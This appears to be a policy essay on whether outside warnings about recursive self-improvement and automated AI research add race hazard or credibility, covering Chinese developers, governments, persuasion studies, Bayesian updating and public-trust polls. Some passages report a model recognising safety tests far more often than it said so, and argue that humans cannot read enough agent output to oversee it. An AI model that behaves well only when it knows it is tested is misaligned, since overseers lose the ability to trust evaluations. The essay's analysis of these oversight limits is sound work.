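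DeepLearning.AI's writers took in a warning and rejected its conclusion. They thought recursive self-improvement was distant, called a temporary global pause a bad idea, and argued that fundamental technology should improve as quickly as possible. They objected that exaggerated fears would deprive people of AI's benefits. Karnofsky's friend, by contrast, reacted by wanting to win a race. A more vivid account of AI's power might only have confirmed the writers' view that the fears were exaggerated.

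### China

The older evidence suggested that developers in China were paying little attention. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI researchers reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that when he raised the idea on the social media site Weibo, people thought it was impossible or years away. He thought Chinese companies just wanted to use AI to make money. Field and colleagues call their international findings speculative. The findings about China rest on a few people's impressions of a very large country. Europeans in the study reported similar scepticism at home.

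Those impressions date from the summer of 2025, and Chinese developers have since become much more vocal. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, spoke to policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, a major state-backed technology event. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she told them "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that she could see an "actionable path" to it. By then it was too late to keep the promising half of the argument from Chinese officials.

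In September, a group from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes the paper as a route towards AI that improves without human intervention. The five stages run from systems that people take the lead in developing to systems that get better at improving themselves. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers hope this approach might reduce the rising cost of developing advanced models, but accept that it will be pointless if building and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth.

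The results so far are much less dramatic than the title. In an earlier experiment, a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying out ways to train a 30-billion-parameter model and modestly improved its test scores. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science it was nonsense to think AI could "magically" produce better and better AI, because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself in the real world. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed. It strongly suggests that its authors are interested in AI that produces better AI, but it is poor evidence that they are close to building it.

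*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported on 2 November that Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has called RSI a critical pathway to AGI. He also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Tencent's chief AI scientist described RSI as "a very plain idea".

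Some of this may be salesmanship, as it may be in America. The editor's introduction to a guest column by Afra in the newsletter ChinaTalk points out that Alibaba's leadership has financial reasons to present the company as focused on AGI, and that its planned spending is far below that of the largest American companies. But The Wire China calls it a misconception that Chinese developers aren't focused on the frontier. Both can be true, since a company can be serious about a goal and still exaggerate how much it is spending on it.

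What Chinese developers think the goal would give them also matters. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising path to AGI, but that they don't envision a rapid explosion driven by software. jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, the most hazardous thing they could still learn from an outside warning is that whoever gets there first may gain a permanent lead. But that idea is already public, since Chow set out the same logic in the South China Morning Post in June while reporting on Anthropic and its Chinese competitors.

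Chinese readers can also find far more detail in their own language than a general warning would give them. An engineer deciding what to work on would learn much more from Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of about 20,000 characters, than from an open letter. The survey covers work up to 21 November on agents that rewrite their own tools, models that edit their own weights, and AI that helps design chips. It concludes that systems have improved parts of themselves but that nobody has closed the full loop. In one analysis, checking whether a change had helped took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost.

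The cautionary half of the argument has also appeared in Chinese publications. The Economic Observer's July commentary proposed five levels of regulation, from ordinary coding assistants, which need no extra limits, to full RSI, which companies could not develop without supervision. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

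*Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down, and some readers think it was expressing its own view rather than announcing a change of policy. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short account of their meeting adds little detail. Chinese officials have at least heard that RSI could be both powerful and dangerous, but it isn't clear whether the power or the danger has made the bigger impression on the people who control budgets.

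### Governments elsewhere

By the summer of 2025, before OpenAI set its dates, the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU's AI Act had both highlighted AI that develops better AI as a key concern, according to Transformer. Yet in August 2026 Field wrote that the debate about recursive improvement "has hardly reached Washington". He may well have been right, because a few specialists can get a risk into a long document without most officials ever thinking about it.

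Something similar happened at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI incidents and hazards. On 7 September, the day after Pachocki published his essay, the database recorded his warning in an entry titled *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026). AI wrote the summary, which carries a notice that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. A warning can evidently enter an intergovernmental database without any official having to consider it.

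Washington has paid more attention since Field wrote, with the Senate briefing in September, the White House accord and the new dialogue with China. Legislators reacted quickly to Wang's post in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated those companies. She wanted an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders responded by repeating his own concerns and citing Hinton.

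Their reactions show that another warning can still prompt calls for restraint. They are weaker evidence that the warning persuaded anyone, because Sanders already had a bill to ban superintelligence, and nobody in Common Dreams' account describes changing their mind. The post may mainly have given people who were already worried a reason to speak up.

Legislators who post on X are also not the officials who worried Karnofsky most. Defence and intelligence agencies rarely publish their reasons for funding a project, so an outsider is unlikely to learn whether a warning made them cautious or competitive. Field recommends that Congress question AI executives under oath, that the government run its own test of how long AI can work alone, and that more money go to ways of verifying a treaty. All of this might help officials restrain a race, but the hearing could also persuade some of them to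 hurry.

### Adding up the hazard

The harm that a warning might do by encouraging a race depends on who hears it. As a rough approximation, the added hazard is a sum over audiences:

*added hazard = Σ (harm if the audience races × change in its chance of racing)*

Suppose there are only two audiences, frontier developers and governments, and each would do one unit of harm by racing. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what one warning might have added years ago, when few people took the subject seriously, and what the same warning might add now.

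| Audience | Added hazard once | Added hazard now |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Governments | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.055 |

The total hazard falls by 63%, so the redundancy claim is mostly right in this example. But governments now account for 91% of the remaining hazard, up from a third. Someone who looked only at the developers would think the hazard had fallen by 95%.

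The developers' figure is low because they are already very likely to race. If a developer is 99% likely to race, a warning can add at most one percentage point. A government that is 30% likely to race could become much more or less likely to, depending on what it takes from the warning. An audience that can't race, such as most of the people who read about RSI in Der Spiegel (2026) last summer, adds nothing directly, though voters may push their governments toward racing or away from it.

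The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption of equal harm. If a government's racing did three times as much damage as a developer's, perhaps because it could spend more or provoke a military rival, the total would fall only from 0.25 to 0.155, or by 38%. A warning that made governments more cautious would have a negative entry in the table. If it cut their chance of racing by two percentage points, the total would be −0.015, so the warning would reduce the hazard overall.

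None of these inputs is known. Field and colleagues' interviews support a low estimate for frontier developers, but they covered what researchers thought and discussed, not how companies respond to warnings. For China, there are now many public statements but almost no evidence of how officials weigh them. For defence ministries, even whether the effect is positive or negative is a guess, and estimating it would take evidence about what persuaded particular officials.

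The sum also leaves out two things that could make the present hazard larger than the table shows. It treats racing as a yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't count a developer that was already racing and speeds up. It also treats the audiences as independent, but a government that decided to race would probably do so by paying or pressing companies to go faster.

Even if a warning adds little hazard today, that wouldn't show that past warnings were harmless or that people who kept quiet in 2010 were mistaken. In the example, the same warning once added nearly three times as much hazard, mostly from developers who hadn't yet decided to race. Developers are hard to tempt today because they are already committed, and if Altman is even partly right about Yudkowsky, earlier warnings helped persuade some of them to commit.

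## What an outside warning adds to credibility and urgency

If a warning hardly tempts developers any more because they have heard it all before, it may not do anyone else much good either. That depends on which part of the warning is new to the listener. A warning about automated AI research can tell people that automation is near, that it is dangerous, whether the evidence is sound, and what to do. The companies now provide a lot of the first two:

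| What a warning can supply | What the companies supply themselves |
|---|---|
| Automation is near | A great deal, including OpenAI's March 2028 date and Anthropic's figures on the research Claude leads |
| It is dangerous | A fair amount, including the essays by Pachocki and Amodei |
| The evidence is sound | Little, since they choose the measures and can redact what reviewers find |
| What to do | Some proposals, such as public tracking of RSI and a wait between models, but Amodei rejects a pause |

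*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) is an outside warning that largely follows this division. Lermen works at MATS Research, part of a programme for AI safety researchers. He cites Pachocki and Clark for the claim that automation may be near, cautions that readers should put statements from commercial labs in context, and says little else about timing. He spends the rest of the paper on why automated research would be dangerous.

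One of his arguments is that people could read only a tiny share of what automated researchers write. If a developer ran 10,000 of them and each wrote 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing power has been growing, that share would fall to about one millionth by September 2030.

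Lermen's estimate of how fast agents write is probably much too high. Chan and colleagues assumed about 500,000 tokens for a research task of up to eight hours, and at that rate 10,000 agents would write 5 billion tokens in a working day. That is still about fifty times what the thousand readers could read, so his conclusion holds even if his speed estimate is far off. Anthropic's later figures on how few transcripts reach a human also support it.

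Lermen also expects automation to help capabilities more than safety, because safety research has fewer reliable scores for an AI to train against. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. Anthropic had already published both numbers, and Lermen connected them to the plan of having AI supervise AI. That plan needs a trustworthy supervisor before anyone has a reliable way to recognise one.

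### Arguing against one's own interest

An outsider seems more credible than a company because they have nothing to sell, though a speaker with an obvious interest can be very persuasive when arguing against that interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. People read an argument, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor, about how much power courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for less power, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

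OpenAI's claim that an automated researcher is close is self-serving, because investors would like it to be true. Pachocki's admission that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning is closer to a statement against the company's interest. On that point he may well be more credible than an outside critic, who would be expected to think OpenAI's safety methods inadequate and has seen less of the evidence.

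The comparison isn't perfect, because readers of the experiment could see no way for a criminal to profit from tougher courts, while critics can see how a company might profit from calling its product dangerously powerful. The most convincing admissions are therefore the unflattering ones, such as OpenAI's figures on how often its agents need help. Outsiders have interests too. A campaign group raises money from people who share its fears, and a well-known sceptic would lose face by changing his mind. Hinton's warnings are unusual among outsiders' warnings because they cast doubt on the value of his life's work.

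Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, combined earlier experiments and calculated that changing the source of a message explained 9% of the variation in persuasion on average. Replacing a non-expert with an expert explained 16%. The 9% is probably too high because it averages only studies that reported significant findings.

*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) found a smaller effect across 53 studies with 4,502 participants. Immediately after the message, a credible source was more persuasive than a non-credible one by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.42 with a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies. An advantage of 0.35 explains only about 3% of the variation in persuasion. The average person who heard the credible source was more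 persuaded than about 64% of those who heard the other one. When attitudes were measured again, about two weeks later on average, the advantage had shrunk to 0.21.

The advantage varied with whether people already had an opinion. Among people who knew at most a moderate amount about the subject, it was 0.75 for those with no opinion and 0.33 for those who had one. A developer who has spent years thinking about automated research probably won't care much who delivers the next warning. An independent speaker could make a larger difference to a voter or legislator who has never heard of RSI and has less else to go on.

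Even the 0.75 fell to 0.35 by the second measurement, so a warning may lose much of its effect during the year it can take to pass a law. Two of the older experiments that Kumkale and colleagues included suggest ways to slow the decline. In one, from 1971, the credible source's advantage fell from 1.62 to 0.39 over four weeks when people encountered the message once, but only from 1.38 to 1.29 when they encountered it repeatedly. In another, from 1953, the advantage vanished after three weeks unless the experimenters reminded people who the speaker was. With the reminder, it was larger than at the start. The 1971 experiment had only 38 people in each condition, so its exact numbers are unreliable. Still, a warning may be worth repeating even if it contains nothing new, because the audience might otherwise forget why it took the first one seriously.

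These experiments covered subjects such as toothbrushing and atomic submarines, and a warning about AI could work differently. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same text about automated research and varying only whether it was attributed to OpenAI, a university scientist or a campaign group. They would have to measure attitudes again some weeks later. They should also ask separately whether people wanted to slow AI down and whether they wanted to make sure their own country won, since a more credible speaker might increase support for both.

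### Choosing a biased adviser

Political scientists have studied the same problem from the advice-taker's side. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advisers who lean one way, even if their advice is no easier to get and he doesn't value the bias for its own sake. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this idea to foreign policy. Suppose a president consults a hawk about a war. The president learns very little if the hawk recommends it, but if the hawk advises against it, the plan probably has a serious flaw. The same objection from a neutral adviser would be weaker evidence of that flaw.

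By this reasoning, a senator who dislikes regulation learns little from a lifelong campaigner for a ban on superintelligence, but would learn more from an investor who had always opposed regulation and now wanted it. This may be one reason that calls for restraint from company staff got so much attention in 2026. The same reasoning suggests that "independent" is too broad a category, because the outside warning most likely to change a sceptical official's mind would come from someone he expected to agree with him.

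A decision maker may not be able to benefit from both a like-minded adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult either or both. The like-minded adviser knows less, and that information may also be redundant. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first have to drop the like-minded one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually drops the informed one.

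A government that relies on OpenAI or Anthropic for facts about automated research depends on companies that know far more than outsiders do and can decide what to disclose. The companies may disclose less if they expect critics to use every admission against them. This is a real drawback of outside pressure and an argument for making disclosure compulsory. Evaluators who work inside a company would also help, because they could have much of its information without sharing all of its interests.

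### Whom the public trusts

Many young Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, which gives outsiders a chance to be more credible when they warn about AI. In August 2026, unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* reported a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. About 75% didn't trust Amodei to deal with AI responsibly, and about 70% didn't trust Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best of the nine people on the list, but 65% didn't trust him either.

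Older voters don't seem much keener on the companies. When asked in a May survey which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of 1,566 registered voters chose none or weren't sure. Google came first with 10%. The figures come from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy that advises on public opinion and so has a reason to present distrust as a serious business problem. But other polls have found similar attitudes. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, and that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use it responsibly.

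Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He thought a public relations campaign wouldn't fix it, but "actually curing cancer" might.

People who distrust these men may still believe some of what they say. The CNBC poll asked whether AI leaders would act responsibly, and someone who thinks Altman reckless could easily believe him when he admits that his product is dangerous. The polls give little sign that Amodei's warnings have earned him the public's trust. Young people in the CNBC poll distrusted him slightly more than they did Altman. He did better in the Veleonis survey, where voters rated executives positively or negatively, with a net rating of −33 to Altman's −51. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so they don't show which man is more credible.

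People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the companies' critics. The advocacy group Public Citizen cites a September 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. This is the best evidence here that the public trusts outsiders, but people can want an expert to test AI without believing the expert's forecast. In the CNBC poll, 36% of young people wanted an independent expert body to regulate AI, slightly fewer than the 40% who preferred the federal government. Voters in the Veleonis survey wanted more federal regulation by a clear margin, yet 83% didn't trust Congress to do it responsibly.

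A letter from university scientists may also add less credibility with supporters of one American party than with supporters of the other. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI itself wasn't a polarised issue, but that supporters of different parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Outsiders may add less credibility in countries where people already trust AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust of AI brands almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, people who trusted the brands outnumbered those who didn't by about 50 percentage points on average. An independent check could be more useful where people trust the companies, but fewer people may ask for one.

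### How much one warning should change a listener's mind

The source of a claim matters less than whether the claim could have turned out differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research will be mostly automated within two years. A company then announces a date for an automated researcher. The listener guesses that the chance of such an announcement was 60% if automation is near and 40% if it isn't, since investors like such dates either way.

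Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies their odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 1.5. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1.5 to 4, so the estimate rises to 27%. Next, an independent group tests whether AI can complete whole research projects unaided. The listener thinks the AI would have a 70% chance of succeeding if automation were near but only a 10% chance if it weren't, so a success multiplies the odds by 7.

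| New information | Ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| A company announces a date | 1.5 | 27% |
| An outsider repeats the company's figures | 1 | 27% |
| An independent test succeeds | 7 | 72% |

The outsider who repeats the figures adds nothing, because he could repeat them just as easily if they were meaningless. The test adds a great deal because it could have failed. A failure would have been three times as likely if automation weren't near, so it would have lowered the listener's estimate of the chance that automation is near from 27% to 11%. Before the result is in, the listener should expect the estimate after the test to average 27%, weighting each possible result by its probability. Someone who pays for a fair test therefore can't count on getting a more alarming message from it.

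Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test on two research questions, and the agents did badly. Their result is useful to a listener mainly because nobody could have been sure of it in advance. It doesn't show that the right estimate for AI is 11%, because they tested particular models last summer and the example's probabilities are made up.

A test is also much weaker evidence when the company being tested controls the data. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company has selected the data so that the test would succeed whether or not automation were near. The ratio then drops from 7 to about 2.1, and a success raises the listener's probability from 27% to only 44%. METR's November report on Anthropic depended on the company's own data, so a reader should discount it somewhat.

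The same calculation applies to someone who nearly always warns. If a campaigner would call automation imminent with a probability of 99% when it was near and 95% when it wasn't, another warning from him should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that it is near from 27% to only 28%. If he said there was plenty of time, the estimate should fall to 7%. His reassurance, like advice against war from Myers's hawk, is more informative than his usual message because it is unexpected.

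That is unfair to a campaigner who gives reasons, because an argument can be good whoever makes it. Lermen's comparison of what agents write with what people can read doesn't depend on how often he has warned before. But a person's past warnings do matter when judging their forecasts, which outsiders often have to take on trust. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later when progress was slower than they had expected, then earlier after METR's November report. A forecast is more informative when the people making it have revised it in both directions than when they never change it.

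### When repetition amplifies hype

A listener who doesn't track where claims come from can end up much more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose three outsiders repeat the company's announcement and the listener treats each repetition as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. His estimate rises from 27% to 56%, even though nobody has learned anything since the announcement.

The best version of the objection that outside critics amplify company hype is that their independence makes a company's claim sound better supported than it is. For example, a chief scientist says that automated research is close, a critic quotes him as evidence of danger, and a newspaper then reports that even the company's critics think it is close. Outsiders have already added some exaggeration of their own, as GovAI did when it summarised OpenAI's results.

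Outsiders can partly address this problem by keeping borrowed claims separate from their own. Lermen does this fairly well by naming whose forecasts he is using and then asking what would happen *if* they came true. A reader who rejects every date from OpenAI can still assess the rest of his paper. Chan and colleagues include employees of the companies whose figures they cite, so their readers could more easily count the same internal evidence twice.

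Outsiders can also contradict a company instead of amplifying it. A prospective investor in automated research would learn from Kirgis and colleagues that agents still lacked the judgement to run a project alone. Critics would be much harder to accuse of doing the companies' marketing if they publicised such failures as eagerly as they publicise the companies' successes.

Outsiders may be reluctant to publish reassuring results, because these make the danger sound further away. But if they report only alarming results, readers have little reason to believe their warnings. Publishing reassuring results as well makes the next alarming one believable.

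### Less hazard, less benefit

The Bayesian example applies whatever the listener intends to do. Suppose one official would fund a crash programme in automated research if he thought automation was more likely than not to be near, and another would support strict limits on the same condition. Neither would act at an estimate of 27%, but both would at 72%. A warning that leaves the estimate at 27% therefore avoids prompting the crash programme, but it also fails to win support for limits.

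The companies' openness reduces both the benefit and the hazard of an outside warning, at least for the claim that automation is near. If everyone already knows OpenAI's target date, an outsider can't do much harm by mentioning it, but can't inform many people either. Adding independent evidence is riskier than repeating public information, because the credibility that makes METR's estimates useful to legislators also makes them useful to rivals.

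The balance is better for the other things a warning can supply. In Conitzer's game, evidence that the winner of a race would lose control of its own AI raises *r*, the damage relative to the benefit, which weakens the case for starting. The companies have begun to say this themselves, but it may sound more sincere from someone who isn't also building AI.

Advice on what to do is least likely to tempt anyone to race. An official who reads a proposal for inspecting data centres learns how others might stop him, but finds very little reason to join a race. Companies also propose remedies, but they have an obvious reason to prefer ones they can accept. Anthropic's suggested wait between models would slow the company down, while the ban that Casar wants would stop it. The ban may be unworkable, and people who don't run a company can easily underestimate what a rule would cost. But without outside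 proposals, legislators could choose only among rules suggested by the companies they regulate.

Such a debate seems to have public support. In the survey that Public Citizen cites, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. But people can favour rules in general without caring much when they arrive, so outsiders could add urgency.

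Morning Consult found that fewer people were worried about threats to human civilisation than about misinformation, lost jobs and privacy. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Many people's sense of how much time there is may therefore be out of date.

OpenAI's target date conveys urgency only to someone who knows what an automated researcher is and how long a government takes to respond to one. At the start of December 2026, March 2028 is about 15 months away. If a law took 18 months to draft, pass and put into force, legislators would have had to start three months earlier to have it in place by then. An outsider can explain this to them without endorsing the date, by asking what they would regret not having done if OpenAI turned out to be right.

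An urgent warning can weaken the warner's credibility if the forecast is wrong. In the autumn of 2027, people will remember that Hinton told lawmakers they had "maybe a year". If nothing much has happened by then, they will have some reason to discount his next warning, even if he was wrong by only a year. An outsider who explains why preparation takes a long time risks less credibility, because that explanation remains true even if OpenAI misses its date.
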